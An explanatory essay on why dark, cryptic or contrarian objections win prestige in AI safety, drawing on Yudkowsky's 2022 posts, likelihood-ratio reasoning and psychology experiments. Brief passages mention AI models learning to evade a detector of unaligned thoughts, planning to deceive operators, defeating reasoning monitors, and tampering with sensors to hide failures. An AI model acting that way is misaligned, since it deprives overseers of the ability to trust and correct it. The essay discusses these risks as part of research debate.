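# Why dark and contrarian objections earn prestige in AI safety, and how to judge them

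## What a profound-sounding objection is and why its reception matters

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They propose alignment plans, which are ways of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, such as training it on human ratings of its answers or searching its internal computations for signs of deception. An objection is a claim that such a plan will fail or is not worth pursuing. Nobody can yet test these plans on the far more capable systems that worry researchers most, so the field relies heavily on argument. People sometimes credit an objection because it is bleak, cryptic or contrarian, or because a senior figure made it, though an objection with all of these features may still be correct.

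Much of the arguing happens in public, on a few linked forums. LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human reasoning and became the main meeting place for people worried about AI. The Alignment Forum hosts the more technical posts, which also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's donors pay for a good deal of AI safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on alignment years before the large AI companies did. His opinions are unusually influential on all of these sites.

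### A newcomer asks for the details

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had not solved alignment and that humanity was not going to survive. Soon afterwards, someone who had joined the community a few months earlier and was frightened by the mood there asked other members to make the case that things were as bad as Yudkowsky believed. The newcomer listed nine assumptions that this despair seemed to depend on, from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more) is possible at all to the claim that it will soon end the world unless somebody takes drastic action. Most of them looked heavily disputed. The newcomer summed up Yudkowsky's announcement as "I've tried and couldn't solve it" and did not find it persuasive without more details, but acknowledged that they might be missing context.

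One member answered the list point by point, and the newcomer came away more or less convinced on four of the nine points. Another member recommended trust. This member believed in the big bang without being able to explain it, because reliable people understood it, and thought it reasonable to treat AI doom the same way. The newcomer replied that the people one trusts disagree. The newcomer greatly admired Roger Penrose's physics, for example, but doubted his view that consciousness is not algorithmic.

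Yudkowsky also answered, opening with a small example of how much the newcomer was missing, which several readers found rude. He then argued that educating and restraining AI builders would not be enough, because nobody knows a method that even a careful builder could use, and if one group holds back, the next in line goes ahead. A reader disputed part of this, arguing that recklessness and the lack of a method could each be enough to cause disaster, so it was wrong to deny that recklessness was a source of the problem.

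Yudkowsky's comment claims that no known method exists for a careful builder to follow. The comment sounds like a master correcting a pupil, and Yudkowsky is the most prominent pessimist in the field, but a reader can consider the claim apart from both, as the person who disputed it did. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the April announcement, deliberately separates claim from tone. It restates the announcement as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do this is to adopt a mindset of "dying with dignity". It then assumes the first two and argues only against the mindset, which sounded demotivating and depressing to the author.

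### Vague objections

A vague objection does not say which step of the plan fails, how, or what would show it. Bleakness is a separate matter, and the April announcement had examples of both vague and specific bleakness. Yudkowsky wrote that the schemes of Paul Christiano, a researcher who had proposed ways for AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, were incredibly complicated and had no chance of working in time. That sentence gives a reader nothing to check. (He had argued with Christiano at length elsewhere, so the vagueness belongs to the sentence and not to everything he thought.)

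His treatment of Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, was just as gloomy, but it laid out a sequence of events. He predicted that Olah's tools would at best let somebody warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do about it, nobody would know how to build a system without the fault, and the managers would carry on because rivals were close behind. One can argue with this prediction because evidence could count against it, such as a company that stopped after such a warning or a repair technique that worked.

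On 5 June, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) supplied the details the newcomer was missing, in forty-three numbered points. Some are very specific. According to one, training a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts will partly favour better thoughts and partly favour thoughts that the detector misses. This identifies which step fails and how, and it suggests an experiment. In another, Yudkowsky claims that no candidate plan survives his "instantly pointing at the giant visible gaping holes" in it. To check that claim, a reader has to go through the rest of the list and work out which plan each point is supposed to break.

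Reassurance can be vague in the same way. In the companion thread, *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*, one contributor argued that there are too many unknowns for anybody to estimate the probability of survival. This is a fair objection to a 99% forecast of doom, but it applies equally to a confident forecast of survival and has no bearing on whether any particular plan would succeed.

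### Status, deference and likelihood ratios

Status is the respect, attention and influence that a community gives a member. Deference means moving one's belief toward another person's because that person holds it, not because of their argument. The member who trusted cosmologists about the big bang was recommending deference. This is reasonable because, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) argues, there are too many important questions for anyone to study them all. The essay also lists dangers, including information cascades, in which each person copies the people before them and a widely shared belief ends up based on very few independent judgements. Deference can also make a question look settled when it is not.

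One way to think about how much someone else's gloomy verdict should change a listener's mind is to use a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a used-car buyer asks a mechanic to inspect each car, and 20 of every 100 cars on the market have a serious fault (all figures here are invented). The first mechanic is gloomy by temperament and warns against 90% of the faulty cars but also 80% of the sound ones, which gives him a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. Out of 100 cars, he warns against 18 faulty ones and 64 sound ones, so his warning raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 22%. The second mechanic warns against 60% of the faulty cars and only 10% of the sound ones, which gives her a ratio of 6. She warns against 12 faulty cars and 8 sound ones, so her warning raises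 the chance of a fault from 20% to 60%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The buyer starts at odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is the 60% above.

The gloomy mechanic catches more bad cars than his colleague. A buyer who remembers only the times the gloomy mechanic was right will think him the better judge. The buyer actually learns more from his rare approval than from his warnings, since approval cuts the chance of a fault from 20% to 11%. If either mechanic points to a cracked weld, the buyer can look at it, and then the mechanic's habits hardly matter.

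Overcrediting an objection means changing one's view of a plan more than the objection's content and its source's reliability justify. A buyer who jumps from 20% to 60% on the gloomy mechanic's word has overcredited him, even if the car later breaks down.

The same calculation applies to reports of failure. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in December 2020 that the research push the institute began in 2017 had "largely failed". A capable group would probably fail if alignment were out of reach, but it might well also fail if alignment were merely very hard, as first attempts at very hard problems tend to. The report alone therefore has a likelihood ratio above one, but probably not far above. The details the newcomer rightly asked for would change that: which approaches the group tried, why each failed, and whether the same reasons would make approaches MIRI didn't try fail too.

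### How an objection escapes questions

Communities can reward an objection in ways that also spare it from this sort of questioning. The report later covers three such rewards: deference to a senior person's intuition, the reply that a doubter lacks security mindset, and prestige for breaking plans, which means finding flaws that make them fail. Security mindset is the habit, taken from computer security, of asking how a system could fail under attack instead of how its designers want it to work.

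Imagine a seminar at which a researcher proposes that a second AI model read the written reasoning of a first and raise an alarm at any sign of deceit. A listener remarks, "That won't survive contact with real intelligence." The researcher asks which step breaks. The discussion could then go several ways:

- Somebody points out that the listener has thought about AI for twenty years and has a strong feeling about this. The conversation moves to the listener's career, and the monitoring model drops out of it.
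- Somebody answers that a person with security mindset would not need to ask. The question now counts against the researcher, and asking it again makes things worse.
- The audience admires the remark, credits the listener with having broken the plan, and turns to the next proposal. Nobody has established that there was a flaw.

After any of these reactions, the researcher still does not know which step of the plan to repair, even though the listener may have excellent instincts, the researcher may be naive, and the plan may be broken.

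### Two ways to be wrong

A community can take an empty objection seriously, or dismiss a true one because the person making it cannot put it into words. From the outside, the two cases look much alike. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) gives an example from reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction. Its author meets people who raise a concern, sometimes concede that it does not hold up, remain uncomfortable, and then think of another. Such a person may be determined to oppose the technology whatever anyone says, or may have a sound intuition that they have not yet managed to state.

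Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives the fullest account of the harm done by dismissing an objection. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or sits in a common blind spot. He argues that leaders will probably delay releasing an AI system while it has an unsolved problem they understand, but will release it despite illegible ones. Work on legible problems then brings the release date forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. On this reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

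Dai's argument assumes that leaders won't release systems with problems they can see, and a commenter on his post doubted this. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders release systems despite obvious faults, then work on legible problems speeds up release less than Dai fears. But a field that ignores a true warning is still worse off, because nobody prepares for the failure.

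Readers also wanted examples, and the post had none. Dai explained that this was partly deliberate, since people tend to dismiss any example that is truly illegible to them. He may well be right, but someone with an empty objection could give the same explanation. He soon published a list anyway, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while accepting safety constraints that rivals ignore. By his account, some of the problems had become more widely understood over the years, but he doubted that all of them could. An objection that is hard to explain today can evidently become clear later, so there is good reason to help its author with the wording before rejecting it.

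The opposite error keeps researchers from useful work. The same commenter worried that Dai's advice might pull scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". Another claimed that a popular maxim, that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing a person can do, had frightened people out of trying new and concrete alignment ideas. A third thought the missed opportunities were smaller than the harm from advancing capabilities, and admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias. These are claims from a comment thread, and nobody there counted abandoned projects. The stakes are easier to see at MIRI, where pessimism about technical work changed a whole organisation's priorities. MIRI (2024) expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and its April newsletter that year explained that the institute had become increasingly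 pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. The change was overdue if that judgement is right, but otherwise the field has lost technical work from some of its most experienced researchers.

If the field credited every dark objection for safety's sake, it would drop each plan at the first grim remark and end up without one. Yudkowsky's premises seem at first to support treating dismissal as the worse mistake. *AGI ruin* holds that humanity must get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure leaves nobody to try again. But it also holds that if careful developers merely refrain, others will build the dangerous system a few years later, and that a world which survives has a written plan. In the healthier world Yudkowsky describes, people who hear about a lethal problem have to do more than believe the objection. They respond with either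 a plan for solving the problem or a reason why it should not arise, and they don't put the objector off with "How can you be sure that will happen". The objector gets no special status for pointing the problem out.

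## Whether harsh or obscure statements make a speaker seem intelligent

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people judge critics, mostly by showing volunteers book reviews, product reviews and short stories about colleagues. In some experiments a harsh judgement made the critic seem more intelligent, but in others it made the critic seem less expert and less honest. The audience's expectations probably explain part of the difference. Fewer studies have examined obscure statements, but they suggest that people attribute to a trusted speaker meaning they supplied themselves.

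### The harsh book reviewer

Teresa Amabile ran the best-known experiment on whether harsh critics seem more intelligent in the early 1980s. As Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014) describes, she took excerpts from two book reviews that one critic had written for the same issue of *The New York Times*, removed the critic's name, and reworded each excerpt to produce a favourable version and an unfavourable one. She asked 55 students to judge the reviewer's intelligence. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also crueller and less warm. Most of them also thought the negative reviewer was more competent.

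In *Brilliant but Cruel*, Amabile (1983) found that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. Better writing therefore does not seem to explain the effect. Her edited excerpts differed in their balance of praise and blame but kept the same content. She also used unedited excerpts from real reviews, so the result probably did not come from her rewording. Her explanation was that people hold rough assumptions about which behaviour goes with which trait, and they associate finding fault with intelligence.

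A year earlier, Amabile and Ann Glazebrook had studied the critics themselves. In two experiments, according to a summary of this research in Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), people judged more harshly when they felt unsure of their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status than their own. The two papers' findings fit together, since insecure people turn to criticism and the criticism makes them look clever. Justin Berg, who has tested how well different people judge new ideas, worries that this incentive leads people to undervalue the most creative ones.

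The earlier paper may be more useful for judging an objection, because it concerns how much a listener can learn from a criticism. In an invented example, a junior researcher privately objects to 60% of the bad plans she sees and 20% of the good ones, so her objections have a likelihood ratio of 3. In front of a room of senior people, she becomes harsher and objects to 80% of the bad plans and 50% of the good ones, and the ratio drops to 1.6. She catches more bad plans, but each objection is weaker evidence that a plan is bad. Amabile and Glazebrook measured how harsh people were, not how accurate, so their results don't show whether real critics lose accuracy in this way. But a listener who knows that a critic has an audience to impress has a reason to examine the content of the criticism more closely.

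### Cynics who seem clever

Amabile's students judged the author of a single review, whereas Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) studied a general outlook, cynicism, in *The cynical genius illusion*. They defined cynicism as the belief that self-interest is the ultimate motive behind everything people do. They first tested whether people think cynics are clever and then whether cynics actually are.

In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online read about a cynic and an idealist and chose which of the two would do better at various tasks. Some tasks were intellectual, such as solving a maths problem or proofreading an essay, and others were social, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. The participants also guessed which person would score higher on various mental abilities. On average, they picked the cynic for 70% of the intellectual items and only 6% of the social ones. Participants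 who were not cynical themselves answered similarly.

The 70% was sensitive to wording. "Idealistic" can suggest gullibility, so in a second experiment, with 190 people, Stavrova and Ehlebracht called the other person's view "positive" instead. They also dropped the social tasks, in case participants had been giving the cynic the intellectual tasks to make up for giving the other person the social ones. The cynic's share fell to 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. In a third experiment, 137 German students saw two people's answers to a questionnaire, and the cynic's share was 62%. In a fourth, 152 British adults could choose any mixture of the two characters for each task, and their ideal person for intellectual work was 56% cynic. People do seem to associate cynicism with intelligence, but only mildly when the other person doesn't look naive.

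Large surveys show the opposite pattern. Among 9,197 German adults, those who did better on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computing tended to be less cynical, with a correlation of −0.25. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) Among 879 young Germans, higher ability at 16 to 18 predicted lower cynicism one to seven years later, with a correlation of −0.17. In the largest dataset, which covered 192,115 people in 30 countries, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with literacy and the same with numeracy.

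These relationships are weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.16 means that about 55% of the more cynical half of the population are in the lower half for literacy, and 45% are in the upper half. Being more cynical than average therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 for below-average literacy. A listener who takes cynicism as a sign of intelligence has the direction wrong, but the bigger mistake is treating cynicism as strong evidence either way.

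The relation between cynicism and competence also depended on the country. Stavrova and Ehlebracht graded countries by how well they controlled corruption and upheld the law. Highly competent people were more cynical where institutions were worse, whereas people with the lowest scores were about equally cynical everywhere. The correlation between cynicism and literacy was −0.29 in Denmark, which had the best institutions in the sample, and −0.07 in Russia, which had the worst. Singapore was an exception, with strong institutions and a correlation near zero. Competent people apparently adjust their cynicism to their surroundings, so a listener can learn something about a place from the cynicism of someone who adjusts it.

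Cynicism about people is also different from pessimism about a plan. A researcher who doubts that a monitoring model can catch deception has expressed no opinion of human nature. But some bleak arguments in AI safety do depend on a view of human nature, including Yudkowsky's forecast that managers would ignore a warning of deception because their rivals were close behind. The survey results are more relevant to arguments like his than to technical doubts, but they describe the average cynic and can't settle whether his forecast is right.

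People can think a cynic useful for one purpose without wanting one in charge. In *Cynical, But Useful?*, Spiridonova, Stavrova and colleagues (2023) gave 244 employees of private businesses a profile of a manager called Jamie, described as cynical to half of them and trusting to the rest. On a seven-point scale, they rated the cynical Jamie better at preventing misconduct (4.67 against 3.87) but much worse at encouraging people to do more than their duty (2.80 against 4.96). In a second study, participants were less willing to hire a cynical manager, offered a lower salary and expected worse performance. This reluctance shrank in a third study, where the job description stressed preventing misconduct. Members of a field that aims to prevent disasters may see their work as that sort of job, so bleak people may seem better suited to it than to other work.

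### Reviewers who lose credibility

Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, report twelve studies that mostly count against Amabile's result. In the first, half of the 347 undergraduates read a five-star review that praised a blender, and the other half read a one-star review that criticised it on the same topics in similar vocabulary. The students rated how expert, credible, unbiased, trustworthy and honest the reviewer seemed. The average rating was 3.60 for the critical reviewer and 4.31 for the favourable one.

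Kim and Goodman tried to eliminate the gap by varying the product, the number of stars and the reader's purpose. A disappointed wine drinker might look foolish for having picked the wine, so in one study some reviewers had won the bottle at an event, but the gap was the same size. It also remained when readers had to decide whether to avoid a blender, which should have made criticism welcome, and when they had just read an article warning about fake reviews. One study, which varied how long the reviewer had been a member of the site, found no reliable difference (4.12 against 4.24).

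Pooling the studies in the middle of the paper, including the failed one, gives a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve and one reader of each review is picked at random, the reader of the positive review would give the higher rating to their reviewer about 61% of the time. The penalty for the critic is real but moderate, and many readers still thought well of the critic.

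Critics lost credibility even when they had a credential. In a study of hiking-trail reviews with 254 students, some reviewers had a badge that identified them as a verified park ranger. The badge raised average credibility from 4.34 to 5.06, and a negative review lowered it from 5.07 to 4.38. The two effects were additive, which implies that a ranger who criticized a trail seemed about as credible as an unknown walker who praised it.

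A change in what readers expected did remove the penalty. Most online reviews are favourable. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, 68% give four or five stars. Kim and Goodman suspected that a negative review loses credibility because it breaks this pattern, and that readers find it easier to doubt a stranger than to revise their view of a product. If so, a critic should face no penalty when readers expect complaints or have no expectation.

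Two studies tested this. In one, 200 people read about a vacuum cleaner, and some learned that it was the first and only product of a brand they had never heard of. In the other, 372 students read reviews of batteries and chocolates, which people expect to get good ratings, and of public car parks and driver's licence offices, which people expect to get bad ones.

| What people reviewed | Credibility of the critic | Credibility of the person who praised it |
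|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, brand not described as new | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner, new brand | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| Batteries and chocolates | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Car parks and licence offices | 4.21 | 4.24 |

In both studies the gap disappeared. The differences for the new brand and for the car parks and licence offices are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who complained about a licence office seemed about as credible as someone who praised it, even though the praise was unexpected. Expecting negativity protected the critic from a penalty, but there is no sign that it made the critic more credible than the person who gave praise.

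### Why the two sets of results differ

Kim and Goodman's account could explain why Amabile's reviewers suffered no penalty. People expect newspaper critics to distinguish good books from bad ones, so a hostile review breaks no rule. But that expectation alone doesn't explain why Amabile's students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent.

Kim and Goodman mention another idea that might explain why the two sets of results differ. Experts tend to give lower ratings than the public does, because they know more and have higher standards, so readers may take severity as a sign of expertise. This makes sense for a professional critic, but much less for a customer reviewing a blender, who needs no training to dislike it. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, though one could test it by showing people equally harsh reviews from a professional and from a customer.

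The experimenters also asked different questions. Amabile asked her students about intelligence, competence and expertise, while Kim and Goodman averaged expertise together with trustworthiness and, in most studies, honesty. A reviewer who seemed clever but spiteful would score high on Amabile's measure and in the middle on theirs. This probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because in several of Kim and Goodman's studies two of the three questions were about expertise and knowledge, and critics still scored lower (4.57 against 4.94 in one with 404 participants). Impressions of warmth may have affected the other answers too, since critics did much worse (3.15 against 4.61) in Kim and Goodman's final study, which combined competence, likeability and warmth in a single score.

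Amabile's 55 students judged versions of only two reviews, both by one critic, so the result could depend on something peculiar to those reviews. Kim and Goodman used hundreds of people per study and many products. For several studies, they also registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. However, theirs is a working paper from June 2023, and all their texts were consumer reviews.

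Amabile's experiment seems never to have been directly replicated. Kim and Goodman cite only the original papers, though they had good reason to cite a replication if one existed. A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with the same method but more people and more reviews. Until then, "negative people seem smarter" is best treated as a finding about some book reviews in the early 1980s. It may well hold for other expert criticism, but it clearly does not hold for reviews of blenders.

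### How obscurity earns credit

People admire obscure statements as well as harsh ones. Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, tried to explain why in *The Guru Effect* (2010). An unclear remark normally counts against the person who makes it, but when readers admire a thinker, they often judge a passage profound because they have failed to grasp it.

Suppose that, at the seminar on monitoring a model's written reasoning, a respected researcher replies instead, "You are measuring the shadow of the question." (The remark is invented, and so are the listeners.) On Sperber's account, a listener might go through these steps:

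1. She trusts the researcher, so she assumes that the remark means something worth knowing. From a stranger, she would have taken it for muddle.
2. Because she expects a reward, she works at it. Eventually she thinks of a possible meaning: the written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the model's behaviour.
3. She credits the researcher with this thought, although she worked it out herself. The remark still seems larger than her reading of it, so she suspects that there is more to find.
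4. Her trust in the researcher grows, and she will work even harder on the next obscure remark.

A colleague of hers does the same but arrives at a different meaning, that the monitor might share the blind spots of the model it watches. They agree that the remark was deep. Each takes the other's admiration as confirmation, and neither notices that they are admiring two different objections. Sperber argued that this can escalate across a whole population, as people's admiration reinforces other people's. This resembles the information cascades that make deference risky, except that people can copy each other's respect for a speaker without sharing any belief about what the speaker meant.

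Trusting an expert enough to think about a puzzling remark is often sensible, and difficult writers are sometimes worth the effort. The worry that written reasoning may not match the underlying computation is also serious, and the plan may fail because of it. But the listener came up with that worry herself, and the researcher may have meant something else or nothing in particular. She should therefore judge it as her own idea and give it no extra weight for the researcher's twenty years of experience.

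Sperber did not test his argument experimentally. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) later tested something close to the first step in a study of what they called the Einstein effect. They showed about 10,000 people in 24 countries meaningless but impressive-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist, in every country and at every level of religious belief, although the difference was smaller among the more religious. Because the statements had no meaning, any difference in credibility had to come from the supposed author.

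In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a computer had assembled from vague buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Many participants found them at least somewhat profound. People who relied more on intuition and less on deliberate analysis tended to give higher ratings. So vocabulary can make a statement seem profound even when readers have no speaker to trust, and habits of analysis seem to offer some protection.

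Neither experiment tests the rest of Sperber's mechanism. Volunteers rating a sentence have little reason to spend long interpreting it, and they see no later remarks by the same speaker that they could trust more as a result. The runaway admiration Sperber describes would take months or years to develop among people who know each other.

*How to Seem (and Be) Deep* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives nearly the opposite account of what makes somebody seem deep. Yudkowsky recalls a discussion group about death where somebody offered the familiar thought that death gives life meaning. He replied that if people got hit on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would soon invent reasons why this was good for them, but nobody who wasn't already being hit would ask for it. Afterwards another participant told him how deep he was. His reply was perfectly clear, and he thought it seemed deep because it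 came from a coherent view that his listeners hadn't met and was only one step away from what they already believed. He thought someone who went several steps further would just seem confusing.

This is one man's recollection of one conversation, but it suggests one way a contrarian can earn prestige honestly. An unfamiliar, well-explained objection may impress people because it taught them something. It can also impress them when it is wrong, since being new to the audience doesn't make it more likely to be true. Ideas also stop seeming new over time, and the remark that amazed a discussion group in 2007 would be commonplace on LessWrong.

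### Contradicting the room

Both Yudkowsky and the invented researcher contradicted somebody in front of others. *Dominant Jerks* reports two experiments, with 635 British participants in all, on what bystanders conclude from this. In the first, participants read about four colleagues on a coffee break. Three of them agree that Messi is the best footballer ever. The fourth, Allan, then says that Ronaldo is the best, and the others either nod along or shake their heads. In a third version Allan just agrees with everybody. (The experimenters swapped the footballers for half the participants and used other topics, such as coffee and green tea.)

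Participants rated Allan most dominant when he contradicted his colleagues and they nodded. He scored 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.47 when they shook their heads and 3.26 when he had merely agreed with them. Participants also thought he was more likely to be the boss when the others gave way. This makes sense, because three people who abandon what they have just said without protest may be afraid of him. In the second experiment, Allan repeated offensive rumours about Jews, black people or Muslims instead of giving opinions about football. He again seemed more dominant when his colleagues accepted a rumour that clashed with their views.

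Participants thought him about equally knowledgeable whether the others nodded along with his opinion about football or rejected it. They rated him somewhat more clever and competent when he contradicted the others than when he agreed with them, about 4.4 against 3.9, but less warm, which is close to the brilliant but cruel pattern. Content still mattered, because contradicting the others about offensive rumours did not consistently raise his competence ratings.

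When a senior researcher at a seminar dismisses a plan in one sentence and nobody asks a question, newcomers may conclude that this person has authority, and they will often be right. They may also conclude that the dismissal was sound. But a room can fall silent because everybody agrees, because nobody understood, or because nobody wanted to look foolish, and newcomers can't tell which from the silence alone. Even colleagues who nod may have no new evidence that the speaker is right.

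### Among technical experts

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels. Kim and Goodman list academia among the settings where their results still need testing. They guess that a critical comment at a seminar could hurt the person who makes it, even if the comment is helpful. They also suggest that a colleague who is always negative may stop losing credibility once everybody expects it. These conjectures give a reason to expect that people in different parts of AI safety will receive bleak remarks differently. Such a remark might hurt its author's standing in a company team about to release a product, but do no harm on a forum where half the posts are bleak.

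Their evidence suggests only that the forum would stop penalizing pessimism. Predicting that pessimists would gain from it requires Amabile's result, or something like it. If pessimists only escape a penalty, a moderator has no unfair advantage to remove, and rules against pessimism would bring the penalty back. If they gain, people who are unsure of their standing have a motive to sound more pessimistic than they are. Finding out which happens in AI safety would require evidence from the field itself.

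Experts have a great advantage over Amabile's students, who had only a few lines of text and no way to check them. A researcher who hears that a detector of bad thoughts will train a system to evade it can run the experiment. She can also question the critic, or remember that the same critic was wrong about a similar plan last year. This should make tone matter less. The advantage is smaller when the objection is too vague to test or concerns systems that don't exist yet. An engineer who calls every bridge unsafe will be proved wrong within a few years as the bridges stay up, but someone who predicts that every alignment plan will fail on a superhuman system can go on saying so for decades without being proved right or wrong. In those cases an expert audience may have little more to go on than the students had.

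Expertise could even strengthen Sperber's mechanism. A listener must find a meaning in an obscure remark before she can credit the speaker with it, and people who know a great deal about neural networks will find more meanings than beginners. On the other hand, Pennycook's results suggest that analytical people are harder to impress with empty sentences. But his experiment used only mystical vocabulary, which most engineers would dismiss. Empty sentences in their own field's vocabulary might impress them more easily.

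The largest gap in the evidence is between what people think of a speaker and what they believe about a plan. Amabile measured what students thought of a reviewer, and the students may have considered the reviewer brilliant and still wanted to read the book. Kim and Goodman came a little closer by showing 420 students a negative or positive review of one trail, then a four-star review of another trail by the same person. Readers who thought the reviewer less credible were less interested in visiting the second trail, which means the impression carried over to the next recommendation. But nobody knew how good that trail was, so the result doesn't show whether readers gave the reviewer too little weight or the right amount. To detect whether people give a critic too much credit, an experimenter would need to use plans with known flaws and measure what people believe about the plans as well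 as what they think of the critic.

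## How to find out whether a community rewards pessimism or optimism

People in AI safety disagree about whether their field rewards pessimism or optimism. Some think bleak opinions improve a person's standing. Others think the field pays people to work on problems that are easier than the ones that matter. Both sides argue mostly from personal experience, but a forum or funder could use fairly simple counts to find out which description fits it.

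### The case that pessimism pays

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay explaining why he distrusted very high estimates of the risk from AI. One reason was that a small, intelligent community had put a lot of work into arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put as much into the counterarguments. The case for danger may therefore seem stronger just because more work went into it. Sempere still thought the risk was important.

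A similar filter works on people, since those who study the arguments and find them weak usually go on to work on something else. Suppose 100 people study them (the figures are invented). Fifty put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, thirty at 20%, and twenty at 60%, so the average is about 20%. If five people from the first group, 15 from the second and 18 from the third then join the field, its 38 members have an average estimate of 37%, even though nobody has changed their mind or gained anything by being pessimistic.

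A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared surveys of risk specialists to surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that is a poor reason to think most philosophers are. Counting the pessimists in a field can't show whether the field rewards them, because people who disagreed may have left. The specialists could still be right, since those who left may have misunderstood the arguments.

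Violet Hour, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an incentive to remain pessimistic. Pessimists often say they would be hugely relieved to be wrong. Violet Hour thinks this is true of one kind of good news but doubts it is true of another. A researcher who predicted that a monitoring plan would fail would probably be glad to hear that somebody had invented a fix, since her prediction was still reasonable when she made it. She may be less glad to hear that her argument never worked, because that would mean her projects were less worthwhile than she thought, her community was less effective, or she reasons less well than she believed. A commenter added that some people's careers and reputations also depend on the pessimistic belief. Violet Hour also says that optimistic conclusions have plenty of incentives behind them too, and that pessimists are not generally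 more likely to reason badly.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) was written by someone who joined the rationalist community around LessWrong in 2011. He or she suspects that members comfort one another by agreeing how terrible things are, which makes the next round of agreement more extreme. The essay guesses that early trauma may lie behind this, but admits that the guess may be wrong, that it would be hard to disprove, and that the danger from AI may be real anyway. It proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if things look much the same in 2028. One reader objected that most people he knew with short timelines expected the critical period to fall around 2032 to 2037. A quiet 2028 would then be likely whether or not they were right, so it would be weak evidence either way.

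The rewards for pessimism are easy to overstate, since few people become AI safety researchers to get rich quickly. But people already in the field can lose a job, a reputation or a circle of friends if the risk turns out to be small.

### The case that easy problems pay

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the field's incentives push the other way. Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, compares most of his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no idea how to solve it, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same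 months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces something small but tangible, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has made progress on something, but can hardly tell whether it makes human survival more likely.

Wentworth notes that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. He adds a second explanation for why people choose easy problems, which he illustrates with a newcomer called Carol. She realises that an AI system could hide its failures from its overseers by tampering with the sensors they rely on. She sees nowhere to start, so she turns back to an easier problem almost by reflex and justifies the choice afterwards.

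Many commenters disputed the examples. One thought it was far too soon to give up on either research direction, since a project can look hopeless at the first obstacle and still succeed. Leo Gao thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might turn out the way AI itself had. Experts on language had dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern matching. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws that later became so important. Wentworth partly agreed, and said interpretability would plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. On interpretability, at least, they disagreed more about how much time was left than about whether the work was good.

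### The commercial interest of AI companies

Companies can reward optimism without asking anyone to lie. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and meets two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, and the other holds views that a motivated reader could stretch to permit racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy, so only the second thinker gains influence, though both may be completely sincere.

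Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a first-hand account of something similar in *What just happened?* (2026). He describes how people in AI safety came to justify fast progress by pointing to an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody could later exploit all at once. For example, if computing power piles up while algorithms lag behind, one new algorithm could cause a sudden and dangerous jump. People concluded that it was safer to make progress now. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help with this problem. Ngo accepted this, but later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the computing power that was supposed to be the danger.

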